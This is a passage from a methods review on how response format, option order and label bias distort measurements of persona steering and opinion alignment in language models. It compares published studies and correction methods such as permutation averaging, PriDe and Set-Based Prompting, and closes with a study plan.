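The table shows a model with no lean of its own and a persona that adds 1 to the log-odds of "agree". Position bias adds 2 when "agree" comes first and subtracts 2 when it comes second. The last column gives the steering gain against a group in which 80 percent agree. With only two options, the alignment score is one minus the difference between the model's "agree" share and the group's.

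| Format | Unsteered agreement | Steered agreement | Change | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 50% | 73% | +23 points | +0.23 |
| "Agree" first | 88% | 95% | +7 points | −0.07 |
| "Agree" second | 12% | 27% | +15 points | +0.15 |
| Average of both orders | 50% | 61% | +11 points | +0.11 |

The persona is equally strong in every row. The measured change varies because the curve that converts log-odds into percentages is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Averaging the two orders restores the 50 percent baseline, so the unsteered model looks unbiased, but the gain is still less than half what it would be without the bias.

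A constant bias in log-odds can shrink a change in agreement but can't reverse it, because probability always rises with log-odds. The bias can, however, turn a gain in alignment into a loss. When "agree" is listed first, the unsteered model's agreement is already above the group's 80 percent, so the same steering that would have brought an unbiased model closer to the group moves this one further away.

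Steering the model may also change the bias. If a persona only removed the position bias, agreement would fall from 88 to 50 percent in one order and rise from 12 to 50 percent in the other. Averaging the two orders would correctly show no change. Real models probably combine both problems. For example, when Williams and colleagues flipped the scale for OpinionGPT, the average answer fell by very different amounts for different groups.

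### Direction

The direction of the effect is the part of a steering score most likely to survive a change of format. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the Political Compass Test to eight open-weight models: four from Google's Gemma 3 family (1 to 27 billion parameters) and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family (4 to 32 billion). Each model answered without a persona, with a centrist persona, and with a persona for each corner of the compass, such as authoritarian-left.

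For each model and condition, the researchers sampled 300 configurations at each of three levels of numerical precision. The configurations varied the language (14 in all), the introduction to the task, the wording and placement of the instructions, the option labels, the order of options and labels, and the wording of the persona. Because these choices allow 134,400 combinations with a persona, the researchers used Latin hypercube sampling, which covers each factor's settings evenly with a limited number of combinations. They read the answers from first-token probabilities.

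Apart from the persona, language was one of the strongest influences, often moving a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on axes that run from −10 to 10. The wording of the instructions, the labels and the option order also had noticeable effects, while numerical precision mattered least in the larger models. Personas could move the larger models much further, creating differences that no single format factor came close to reversing. For example, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist.

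The next table shows how often a model's most probable answer pointed toward the persona's corner, averaged over all configurations. A model that answers at random, or always picks the same position in the list, scores 50 percent.

| Persona | Axis | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian-left | Economic | 50% | 84% | 79% |
| Libertarian-left | Social | 50% | 94% | 89% |
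| Libertarian-right | Economic | 50% | 85% | 76% |
| Libertarian-right | Social | 50% | 70% | 68% |
| Authoritarian-left | Economic | 50% | 89% | 83% |
| Authoritarian-left | Social | 50% | 53% | 46% |
| Authoritarian-right | Economic | 50% | 77% | 67% |
| Authoritarian-right | Social | 50% | 81% | 75% |

The smallest Gemma model shows no sign of responding to the content of the questions. Its average score across option orders is near the center of the compass under every persona, so a researcher who tested only the centrist persona could conclude that steering had worked perfectly.

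The authoritarian-left persona moved all seven models larger than 1 billion parameters in the requested social direction, but usually not past the midpoint. On average, these models gave authoritarian answers to about 37 percent of the social questions without a persona and about 48 percent with it. Debevc and colleagues describe the persona as failing to move most models in the requested social direction, which is too pessimistic because they compare the steered answers with chance instead of with the unsteered answers.

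Cues about a user's politics also shift models' answers in the same direction across formats. These cues raise the same measurement problem as steering instructions, although the user never asks the model to adopt a view. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested two kinds of cue on ten models, using multiple choice and replies of up to 50 words. Three of the ten models scored the replies from 1 to 5.

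One kind of cue was loaded terminology. A question about British military aid referred either to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion" or to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". The other kind was a political premise, such as the claim that immigration depresses wages. Across ten models, both kinds of cue and both formats (multiple choice and text), all 40 average effects went toward the side the cue suggested. Only two lost statistical significance when the researchers allowed for similar results within a topic. They tested a user's stated ideology only in multiple choice, so the large effects of that cue can't be compared with effects in text.

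Incidental text in a prompt can also shift a model's choices. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) placed accounts of failures or of reliable performance before 24 everyday organizational decisions, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. They used six prompt formats and both answer orders. Averaged over eight models, accounts of failures lowered the share of less cautious choices by about 25 percentage points, and accounts of reliable performance raised it by about 25.

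This pattern held in every format for the models as a group, but the direction of the effect in some individual models depended on how the accounts were presented. In a separate test of five models, the researchers delivered the same accounts as the output of a software tool. Mistral Small 3.2 then became less cautious after accounts of failures, reversing its original response. But its original effect was only −5 points, with a confidence interval from −15 to +4, so there may have been little effect to reverse.

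The published evidence therefore supports trusting the direction of a persona's effect when the effect is large and the model is capable enough to use the content of the questions. Small differences are much less reliable. In the test with Phi-3-mini, the 0.04 difference between the liberal and conservative personas changed sign when the scale was flipped. With activation steering, even a large effect in one format may not appear in another. Steering greatly increased letter scores for refusal without clearly increasing refusals in written replies.

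### Size

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing whether the size of a steering gain survives a change of format. The researchers put 206 World Values Survey questions to ten models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, both with and without a persona prompt naming the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic, China, Mexico or Egypt. For each read-out, they used Wasserstein distance to measure how much closer the country prompt brought the model's answers to that country's real answers. They averaged the results over three prompt styles and three arrangements of the options.

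| Read-out | Effect of the country prompts on alignment |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Improved for every model, with the largest gain of the three methods for most models |
| Whole-answer scoring | Improved for every model |
| Generated answers | Improved for every model except Llama 3.2 3B, but changed less for Falcon, Mistral and some larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B |

The paper's abstract states the last result more strongly, reporting that demographic context had "little effect on the free-text generation". To generate this text, the models answered the same multiple-choice questions ten times each rather than writing essays, and software extracted the option label from each reply.

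This makes the weaker effect on generated answers somewhat puzzling. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If every reply had begun with an option label, the generated answers would have matched the first-token probabilities apart from sampling error, and the gains from steering would have matched too. The difference must come largely from replies that began differently or named no option.

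The rule for non-answers may explain part of it. Shen and colleagues counted each reply without a valid option as split equally among all the options. Suppose a human group splits 40/30/20/10 over four options, and an unsteered model gives no valid answer 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks option 4. Dividing its non-answers equally gives 15/15/15/55, an alignment score of 0.63. A persona then makes the model answer every time, with a split of 70/20/10/0 and a score of 0.80, so the steering gain is 0.17. If the researcher drops the non-answers, the unsteered score is only 0.33 and the gain is 0.47. Country prompts that make models answer more often would appear less effective under the equal-division rule than if non-answers were dropped.

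Shen and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the prompts change the model's underlying behavior but the generated text doesn't accurately reflect the change. But for someone interested in what users see, the generated text is the behavior, so a gain that appears only in the probabilities is of limited use.

They also found that whole-answer scoring changed least when they altered the prompts and options. Stability alone doesn't make it the best measure of steering because, as they point out, a method that always gave every option the same probability would measure nothing despite being perfectly stable.

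#### Multiple choice and written replies

The results on user cues show more precisely how effect size depends on format. The table gives the average difference between the two opposing versions of each cue, on a five-point scale.

| Model | Terminology, multiple choice | Terminology, text | Premise, multiple choice | Premise, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.69 |
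| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.82 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.81 |
| Mistral Large | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 2.21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.69 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.79 |

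On average, switching from multiple choice to written replies reduced the effect of terminology from 0.92 to 0.55 and raised the effect of premises from 0.73 to 1.55. Before collecting their data, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues predicted that written replies would generally show larger effects. No single correction factor could convert results from one format to the other, because the two effects changed in opposite directions.

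The task changed along with the format, especially for premises. In multiple choice, the model rated its agreement with a statement such as "Immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers". In the text format, it answered the question "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that answers this question as asked will describe the harm, and the judges will probably score the reply as opposed to immigration. A reply has to challenge the question to be scored as neutral.

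A general tendency to agree can produce the multiple-choice effect of premises. A model that rates every statement 4 out of 5 scores 4 on one side's statements and 2 on the other side's, because the researchers reverse the scale for the second set. The apparent effect is two points, although the content made no difference. In the seven open-weight models, cases where a model agreed with both sides' statements accounted for 38 percent of the average premise effect. The terminology pairs largely avoid this problem because both versions propose the same policy.

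The choice of summary statistic also affects how much results vary between judges. Estimates of the average effect in text never differed by more than 0.35 points across the three judges. The reversal rate, which is how often a change of terminology moved a reply from one side of the neutral midpoint to the other, varied more. In the open-weight models' text replies, it was 7.8 percent with one judge and 20.5 percent with another. Small differences in scoring can determine whether a reply near the midpoint counts as a reversal.

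#### Instructions and reasoning

An instruction unrelated to the persona can also change how well the persona seems to work. In one introduction, Debevc and colleagues told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this introduction moved them 0.59 to 3.12 points toward the authoritarian end of the social axis and at most 0.81 points along the economic axis.

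A general rise in agreement would produce roughly this pattern. The researchers reconstructed the test's scoring and found that agreement counts as left-wing on nine economic questions and right-wing on nine, so a habit of agreeing has no net effect on the economic score. The 43 social questions split 31 to 12, so the same habit does shift the social score. The earlier formula for acquiescence predicts that a model giving the same extreme answer to every question would score about 4.4 points from the center on the social axis, and the researchers report 4.36.

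The introduction clearly increased the share of answers in the requested direction in 18 of 48 combinations of model and persona, clearly reduced it in 15, and had an uncertain effect in the other 15. Agreeing more readily helps a model follow some personas and makes it worse at following others, so one sentence in the instructions can change which persona appears easiest to elicit.

Writing an answer first also moved the models' positions. Debevc and colleagues tested this only in English. They had the model write a reply, then read its probabilities for the option labels after a phrase such as "Final answer key:".

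| Compared with direct multiple choice | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written answer first | −0.65 | −0.72 |
| Thinking mode, then written answer | −1.91 | −1.54 |

Negative values mean further left or more libertarian. Only 12 configurations per model matched exactly, and the intervals for ordinary written answers include zero once they allow for differences between models. A separate comparison of Qwen models with and without thinking mode had many more matched configurations, and the economic shift there was only −0.33. The difference between −0.65 and −1.91 is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of thinking.

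These figures describe changes in position, not in steering gain. The changes would cancel if every persona moved by the same amount, but the study does not establish that. Thinking mode also made the Qwen results vary less between configurations, reducing the area the scores cover on the compass by about half. The narrower spread does not mean that scores from thinking mode are a better estimate of the position in non-thinking mode. The two modes also used different sampling settings, so thinking may not be the only cause of the differences between them.

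Reasoning increased an effect more clearly in the exposure experiments. Accounts of reliable performance moved Qwen3-32B toward less cautious choices by 23.5 points more with thinking mode on than with it off, each measured from its own baseline. Khan and Casper found that asking for reasons could change results far more than changing the number of points on the scale. They had models compare job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. On a preference scale from −1 to 1, asking for reasons changed the results by 0.015 to 0.77, depending on the cultural value. Switching among four-, five- and six-point scales changed them by 0.03 to 0.09, though by a different measure of effect size.

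#### Room to move

Even when the format stays the same, how much acceptance can rise depends on where it starts. Zheng and colleagues' exposure study also tested whether reading unrelated text made models more willing to accept claims about wind energy. Acceptance of false claims rose by 14 points more than acceptance of true ones, but the models already accepted about 89 percent of the true claims. Adding 1 to the log-odds would raise acceptance from 89 to 96 percent, or from 30 to 54 percent. The limited room for true claims to rise, which the researchers acknowledge, could account for some of the difference.

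Adding a neutral option can change the baseline from which steering is measured. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices between two options and concluded that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality. In response, Khan and Casper asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to save a person from one country or a person from another, using every pairing of 11 countries. The model favored some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison.

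The test did not involve steering, but it shows how uncertain a baseline can be. If a persona makes the model "somewhat prefer" the second person, the steering effect on the five-point scale is a quarter of the scale's length. On the four-point scale, the effect is a third of the length if the unsteered model somewhat preferred the first person, and zero if it already somewhat preferred the second.

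The size of a published steering effect is therefore best read as a result for the format in which it was measured. Switching between multiple choice and text changed the average effect of the user cues by a factor of 1.7 for terminology and 2.1 for premises. If two studies used different formats, a difference of that size between their results is weak evidence that one model is easier to steer or that one method steers more strongly.

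### Rankings of models

Models could keep their ranking in a new format even if the sizes of their scores changed, provided that the format changed every model's score in a similar way. In the user-cue results, ranking the ten models by the effect of terminology gives similar orders in multiple choice and text, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. For premises, the correlation is about −0.6, so the order roughly reverses. Qwen 3.6 27B was the most affected by premises in multiple choice but the second least affected in text, while Mistral Large went from seventh to first. Ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the multiple-choice results alone would not have revealed the reversal.

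Position bias can also distort a ranking of models by steering gain. In the log-odds example, two models responded equally to the persona, but even after averaging both orders, the gain was 23 points for the model with no position bias and 11 points for the model with a strong one. The ranking would put the unbiased model first, so it partly measures freedom from position bias. Penalizing stable models or rewarding unstable ones is not enough to correct for this, because Shen and colleagues found that a model's response to country prompts was not necessarily proportional to its sensitivity to format.

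Broad contrasts between groups of models are more stable across formats. In both families that Debevc and colleagues tested, larger models separated the personas more clearly across hundreds of configurations. In the study of user cues, changes of terminology reversed the answers of open-weight models more often than those of the three closed models, both in multiple choice (24.0 against 7.3 percent) and in text (9.8 against 1.2 percent). The difference in text had the same direction with all three judges. But among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna had a reversal rate of 20.9 percent in multiple choice, while the other two stayed below 1 percent, so even this contrast doesn't reliably predict the behavior of a particular model.

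Published steerability rankings can support claims such as "the largest models follow these personas much better than the smallest". But they are a poor basis for choosing between models with similar scores unless the order holds in the response format that matters to the reader.

### Rankings of groups and absolute alignment

The most reassuring evidence on group alignment scores comes from the robustness appendix of Santurkar and colleagues' OpinionQA study, which changed the order of the answer options for unsteered models. The scores shifted slightly, but the overall rankings held. Averaging over many questions probably helped, since a preference for the first option raises agreement with a group on some questions and lowers it on others.

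A stable ranking can still be misleading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that groups with more evenly spread answers tend to look better represented. Shuffling the options does not change how evenly a group's answers are spread, so this artifact could remain after shuffling. The stability of the OpinionQA rankings is good evidence that option order is not their main cause, but weaker evidence that the models reflect some groups' opinions better than others'.

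Rankings by steering gain are less reliable, because the same bias can raise one group's score and lower another's. Suppose "agree" comes first in the earlier example, so the persona raises agreement from 88 to 95 percent. The alignment score then rises by 0.07 for a group in which 98 percent agree, but falls by 0.07 for the group in which 80 percent agree. Without the position bias, both gains would have been 0.23. A researcher could conclude that the model is easier to steer toward the more united group, when the difference comes from the bias's effect on the baseline. The test of models from OpenAI and other developers in the OpinionQA appendix did not address this problem, because it measured unsteered alignment.

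Absolute scores are the least likely to survive a change of format. Khan and Casper gave five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four-point scales. They reversed the order of the answer texts, and separately asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison. A change of format could therefore matter more than a typical difference between national publics. The actual shifts may have been even larger, because the paper's formula gives an effect size of only half the difference between the averages of two conditions with equal numbers of answers.

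For the seven open-weight models in the study of user cues, multiple-choice positions also partly predicted positions in text. Matched scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.58, and 70.6 percent of the pairs fell on the same side of the political scale.

Khan and Casper's steering test shows that the form of the answers can make even the human comparison hard to interpret. They told each model to answer as a typical person from one of the 15 countries and measured the distance between its answers and those of people. The average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. When a program optimized the prompt using examples of real answers, the ratio was 1.94. They conclude that people from another country represent a national public better than a model steered to do so.

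The ratios may exaggerate the failure. If each country's answer is an average over many respondents, it can fall anywhere on the scale, and national averages will often be close together. A model giving one answer per question at a temperature of zero can usually give only one of the scale's fixed points. Suppose two countries average 0.45 and 0.55 on a four-point scale running from 0 to 1. They are 0.10 apart, but the nearest answer available to a model steered toward the first country is 0.33, so even its best possible answer would be 0.12 from the first country, further away than the second country is.

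## Protocols that reduce the artifacts

Researchers have remedies for several of these artifacts, but each remedy works on only some of them, and most of the testing has used exam questions rather than opinion questions. Didenko and colleagues describe cyclic permutation, a form of permutation averaging, as the main established remedy for order effects.

### Averaging over orders and labels

In permutation averaging, the researcher asks the same question with the options in several orders, matches each answer to its option text and averages the results. Using every possible order takes 24 versions of the question for four options and about 3.6 million for ten. Cyclic permutation needs only as many versions as there are options. It moves the top option to the bottom each time, so every option text appears once beside every label. Zheng and colleagues found that other sets of orders with this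 property worked about equally well on exam questions.

A study that already samples many answers can average over the orders without collecting more by dividing its samples among them, as Williams and colleagues did.

Cyclic orders are awkward for opinion scales. A list such as "disagree, agree, strongly agree, strongly disagree" no longer runs from one extreme to the other, and the people in the comparison data never saw the options in such an order. The four-way scheme of Debevc and colleagues keeps the scale intact by using only reversals. The table shows how three models that ignore the question would answer under this scheme.

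| Arrangement | First line | Always picks the first line | Always picks A | Always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Texts reversed | A. Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Labels reversed | D. Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Both reversed | D. Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |

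The model that always picks the first line and the model that always picks the same letter each disagree strongly in two of the four arrangements and agree strongly in the other two. Each model's answers cancel out, so both land at the center of the Political Compass, as random guessing would. With only the original arrangement, the model that picks the first line would look clearly authoritarian.

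A central score after averaging therefore doesn't prove that a model is moderate, since extreme answers can cancel out. To distinguish the two cases, Debevc and colleagues counted how often a model's most probable answer was one of the two "strongly" options. Gemma 3 1B, which showed no sign of responding to content, chose one on 79 percent of economic questions without a persona, so its score is central because extreme answers cancel. Gemma 3 27B with a centrist persona mostly gave mild answers. It chose a "strongly" option on only 21 percent of the questions, and its answers still leaned in a consistent direction.

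The scheme doesn't balance the whole distribution either. A model that always picks the first line gets a 50/0/0/50 split over four options, whereas cyclic permutation would give it 25 percent on each. Compared with the group from the worked example, which split 40/30/20/10, the 50/0/0/50 split has an alignment score of 0.77 and the even split has 0.83. The model has no opinion in either case, so a researcher needs to know what a model that ignores the content would score under the same averaging.

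Neither scheme removes acquiescence, but changing the scoring can help. The test's social questions are unbalanced, so a model that always gives the same answer could appear to answer in the requested direction 72 percent of the time. Debevc and colleagues computed this share separately for questions where agreement is authoritarian and questions where it is libertarian, then averaged the two, which gives such a model a score of 50 percent. In the earlier formula, weighting the two kinds of question equally leaves only the lean, t. This scoring needs no extra calls, but it assumes that the tendency to agree is equally strong on both kinds.

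Averaging also flattens the answer distributions. Zheng and colleagues found that cyclic permutation made the distributions much smoother and changed some answers that the model had given with high confidence. Accuracy on exam questions usually rose, but in opinion research, flatter answers tend to raise alignment with divided groups, and averaging can shrink a steering gain, as the log-odds example showed.

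### Dividing out label bias

PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, estimates how attractive each label is and divides that out. It assumes that the probability of a label is proportional to the model's bias toward the label times its belief in the text beside it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask a small share of the questions, such as 5 percent, in all cyclic orders.
2. For each label, average the logarithm of its probability over those orders.
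3. Exponentiate the averages and rescale them to add up to one. This gives the label bias, called the prior.
4. Average the priors over the questions used for estimation.
5. Ask every other question once, divide each label's probability by its prior, and rescale.

The second step works because every text appears beside every label once. The texts contribute equally to each label's average, so any remaining difference comes from the labels. Each label stays on the same line throughout, so the prior also includes position bias.

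Suppose a model would choose "yes" 60 percent of the time if the option labels had no effect, but label bias multiplies the odds of choosing A over B by four. It would then choose "yes" 86 percent of the time when "yes" is A and 27 percent when "yes" is B. Averaging the two orders gives 56 percent. PriDe recovers a label prior of 80 percent for A and 20 percent for B. Dividing each option's probability in the first order by the prior for its label, then rescaling so the two sum to 100 percent, gives the original 60 percent for "yes".

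If the assumption holds, the same approach also corrects the understated steering effect. In the earlier log-odds example, averaging the percentages from the two orders cut the persona's effect from 23 points to 11. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0 without the persona and 1 with it, which restores the full effect. A researcher who has label probabilities in both orders can calculate this without querying the model again. The method works poorly with only a few sampled answers, because the sampled share may be 0 or 100 percent, which has no finite log-odds. For gpt-3.5-turbo, which did not return probabilities, Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each prompt.

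The evidence for PriDe on exam questions is good. Across 20 models, it reduced the imbalance between labels more than permutation did with a similarly small amount of computation. The estimated priors changed little whether they came from 2 or 20 percent of the questions. They also carried over to other subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers. It does not fix a mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that, in models with a high mismatch, written answers were more stable than first-token probabilities even after corrections such as PriDe.

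PriDe appears not to have been tested on opinion questions or steered models in published work. An opinion scale fits its assumptions poorly, because the cyclic orders used for estimation break up the scale, and a model may treat the reordered options differently. Steering may also change the prior. Zheng and colleagues found that llama-30B avoided the letter C when given only the question but favored C after five worked examples. Like worked examples, a persona prompt adds text to the input, so it seems safer to estimate the prior separately with and without steering.

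A related correction by Zhao and colleagues (2021) estimates the bias from a prompt with no real content and divides it out in the same way. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still have extreme biases toward "yes" or "no", and suggests that such corrections could often remove them. In an opinion survey, though, a tendency to say "yes" may be part of how the model treats users, so a researcher describing a product should report it before removing it. These corrections also need token probabilities. Didenko and colleagues point out that commercial services rarely provide them, so permutation is the practical choice there.

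### Removing the order from the prompt

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) removes the order of the answer options before the model processes them. A language model represents each token partly through a weighted sum of information from the tokens visible to it. A sum is the same in any order, so the model gets the order only from a position number attached to each token and a mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones.

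McIlroy-Young and colleagues' method, Set-Based Prompting, changes both the position numbers and the attention mask. Every option starts at the same position number. The mask prevents each option's tokens from attending to the other options, while tokens after the list can attend to all of them. The researchers prove that swapping two options therefore leaves the output unchanged.

The loss of accuracy was usually modest. On a test of common-sense questions, every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed within the range of its scores under the normal and reversed orders. On MMLU, the team ran all 24 orders for some models. The Llama 2 models did at least as well with the new method as in a typical order, but Llama 3 did about as badly as in its worst order. The models had never seen input in this form during training. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained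 models on such input and improved both accuracy and stability. Finetuning is less useful for describing an existing product, because it changes the model that people use.

The method requires access to the model's internal calculations and separate code for each model family. Its guarantee also fails if the options have numbers or letters, since these imply an order, so the researcher has to list the options as unlabeled texts and compare their probabilities. This rules out scales that exist only as numbers, such as 1 to 10. The method may work less well even on verbal scales, because the model processes "a fair amount" without the information that "a great deal" is also available. No published study appears to have tried the method on opinion questions or steered models, so this concern is untested.

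The table compares the number of queries for 100 questions, when each query returns probabilities for all the options.

| Method | Four options | Ten options | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 100 | 100 | Probabilities |
| Four-way scheme | 400 | 400 | Probabilities, or sampled answers |
| Cyclic permutation | 400 | 1,000 | Probabilities, or sampled answers |
| Every order | 2,400 | About 363 million | Probabilities, or sampled answers |
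| PriDe, estimated on 5 questions | 115 | 145 | Probabilities, or very many samples |
| Set-Based Prompting | 100 | 100 | The model's internals |

The four-way scheme is the sensible default for most opinion studies. It works with any model, keeps the scale in order, and shows how much the arrangement affects the answers, which a correction applied in advance would hide.

### Varying many choices at once

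Besides order and labels, researchers choose how to word the instructions and how to read out the model's answer. Full crossing tests every combination of these settings, so it can show whether one choice changes the effect of another. But four orders, five wordings of the instructions, two kinds of label and two read-outs make 80 versions of each question.

Debevc and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling, which covers more choices with fewer runs. In each set of 300 configurations, every language appeared about 21 times, every instruction wording about 60 times and each of the four arrangements about 75 times. Asking 62 questions under each configuration in a set took 18,600 evaluations, whereas testing every combination would have taken more than 8 million.

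The smaller design gives good estimates of each choice's average effect, but it can't identify every interaction. This matters for steering because a gain that depends on the format is an interaction. A researcher who uses this design should run each sampled configuration with and without steering, so that every gain is measured within a matched pair.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows the risk of reporting only one configuration. It re-examines a well-known result by Argyle and colleagues, who tested whether simulated respondents reproduce the associations between traits such as religion, ideology and voting. The analysis measures how strongly each pair of variables is associated among people and among simulated answers, then correlates the two sets of values. The original correlation was 0.72.

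Cummins repeated the task for 500 respondents with 66 configurations, which varied the model (four were used), its temperature or reasoning effort, the style of persona description (three were used), and whether the model received full or reduced information about the respondent. Only 53 configurations gave enough usable answers, partly because some models refused to predict a person's race, age or gender. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. When Cummins left out race, age and gender, all 66 configurations were usable and the correlations ranged more widely, from 0.01 to 0.86.

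An earlier part of the study used 252 configurations to simulate 85 people's answers to two psychological scales. The real people's scores on the two scales correlated at 0.26, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. In one case, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation from 0.24 to −0.18.

These ranges reflect the model and the amount of information in the persona as well as the response format, and Cummins did not vary the order of the options. The sample of 85 is also small. When he repeatedly split it in half, the correlations in the two halves differed by a median of 0.24, nearly as much as the simulations' 0.26 error. He answers that configurations at temperature zero, which have little sampling noise, covered the same full range. That is a fair reply, but temperature zero may itself exaggerate the spread. Debevc and colleagues found that low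 temperatures made models more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, because a slight shift in probabilities can then change the answer.

Cummins found that choosing the best configuration and reusing it can fail. He selected the best of his configurations on half of the 85 people, where its error was 0.003. On the other half, its error was 0.381. With the 500 respondents, the selected configuration's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. A configuration that did best in one of his studies was below average in the other. He recommends deciding on the measure of success in advance, selecting the configuration on one part of the human data and testing it on another.

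He also recommends a specification curve, a plot that sorts the results of all defensible configurations from lowest to highest and shows the settings that produced each one. In a steering study, the results would be steering gains. The curve is more informative than an average over formats, since gains of +10 points in half the formats and −10 in the other half average to zero. But the researcher decides which configurations count as defensible, and a longer list tends to produce a wider range. The median, the middle 90 percent and the share of formats with a positive gain are therefore better summaries than the two extremes.

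Software can automate much of this work, though researchers still have to choose which robustness checks their study needs. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents a free Python package that can reverse or shuffle options, change labels, add or remove a middle option, drop the option to refuse, and switch between read-outs. The package also has an interface for people who don't program.

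The researchers also tested the effect of putting several questions in one prompt. Ten models played 7,530 American survey respondents and rated their feelings toward 16 social groups from 0 to 100. The researchers asked the questions in separate conversations, one after another in the same conversation, or all in one prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, where distance is the Wasserstein distance from real subgroups on the 100-point scale.

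| Presentation | Calls per person | Input tokens per person | Total computing time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | 16 | 4,288 | 3 h 22 min | 14.73 |
| One conversation | 16 | 8,216 | 9 h 29 min | 14.18 |
| All in one prompt | 1 | 723 | 1 h 35 min | 13.56 |

Asking all the questions in a single prompt took the least computation and brought the answers about 8 percent closer to those of the real groups than separate conversations did, while accuracy for individuals barely changed. Most other models also did better with a single prompt, but Gemma 3 4B did worse. Kreutner and colleagues recommend a single prompt as the default when the persona description is long, but advise checking how it performs on the particular model. Answers given in the same prompt can influence one another, so separate conversations are safer when the researcher wants to know how a model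 answers a single question from a user.

### Matching the protocol to the purpose

Evidence supports using restricted generation or stated distributions to predict how people answered a survey. In *Survey Response Generation*, restricted choice did best for individual votes. Stated distributions are usually better for groups, as Meister and colleagues also found. Kreutner and colleagues compared the two by total variation distance in a further analysis of the same simulations. Stated distributions were closer to the human groups by 0.168 on the Pew questions, 0.074 on the 2016 US vote and 0.057 on the 2017 German vote. The difference on the 2025 German vote was not significant.

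Permutations are still necessary with restricted generation. In *Survey Response Generation*, restricted choice with 7- to 8-billion-parameter models reached an agreement of only 0.49 across option formats, well below that of the largest models.

Some human data can improve a prediction further. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that about 100 human responses, roughly 1 percent of a full survey, were enough to bring the bias in population and subgroup estimates within 5 percent. This kind of correction removes error from any source, so the researcher doesn't need to know whether the format caused it. It doesn't help when the goal is to describe what a model tells its users, because no human answers define the right result.

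To describe what users see, the best choice is probably free text in response to realistic prompts, with validated coding and a closed-format check. This advice rests more on judgement. There is good evidence that closed formats can misstate effects in written replies, as they did for refusal and for political premises. But the studies discussed here did not compare their free-text prompts with records of real conversations, so it is plausible but untested that free text is closer to ordinary use. The closed-format check is useful because it doesn't depend on the coder. If both formats show a shift in the same direction, a coding error is unlikely to explain the result. If they don't, researchers should report both results rather than average them.

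### A study plan

Suppose a researcher wants to know how far a persona prompt moves a model on 100 opinion questions. Asking each question with and without the persona, in the four arrangements, with ten sampled answers each time, takes

100 questions × 2 conditions × 4 arrangements × 10 samples = 8,000 calls per model

Prompts in the separate conversations in Kreutner and colleagues' test were about 270 tokens long. At that length, the total is roughly 2.1 million input tokens. The next table shows how precisely this estimates the share of answers that agree with a statement when that share is near 50 percent.

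| Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Change on one question, all arrangements | 11 points |
| Average change over the 100 questions, all arrangements | 1.1 points |
| Average change over the 100 questions, one arrangement | 2.2 points |
| Difference between the average changes in two arrangements | 3.2 points |

The plan can therefore detect whether the persona's effect differs between two arrangements by more than about 6 points, but it provides little information about any single question.

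These errors apply only to the 100 questions chosen. If the persona's true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for similar questions in general is 2.3 points. Using 200 questions with five samples each takes the same number of samples and lowers it to 1.8, so more questions are better than more repetitions for estimating an average change. This doesn't carry over to alignment scores, because small samples distort the answer distribution for each question. Even with 40 answers per question, a model that perfectly matched a group whose answers split 40/30/20/10 would appear to be about 0.10 away in total variation distance. Scoring 40 randomly drawn human answers the same way gives a realistic ceiling for the model's score.

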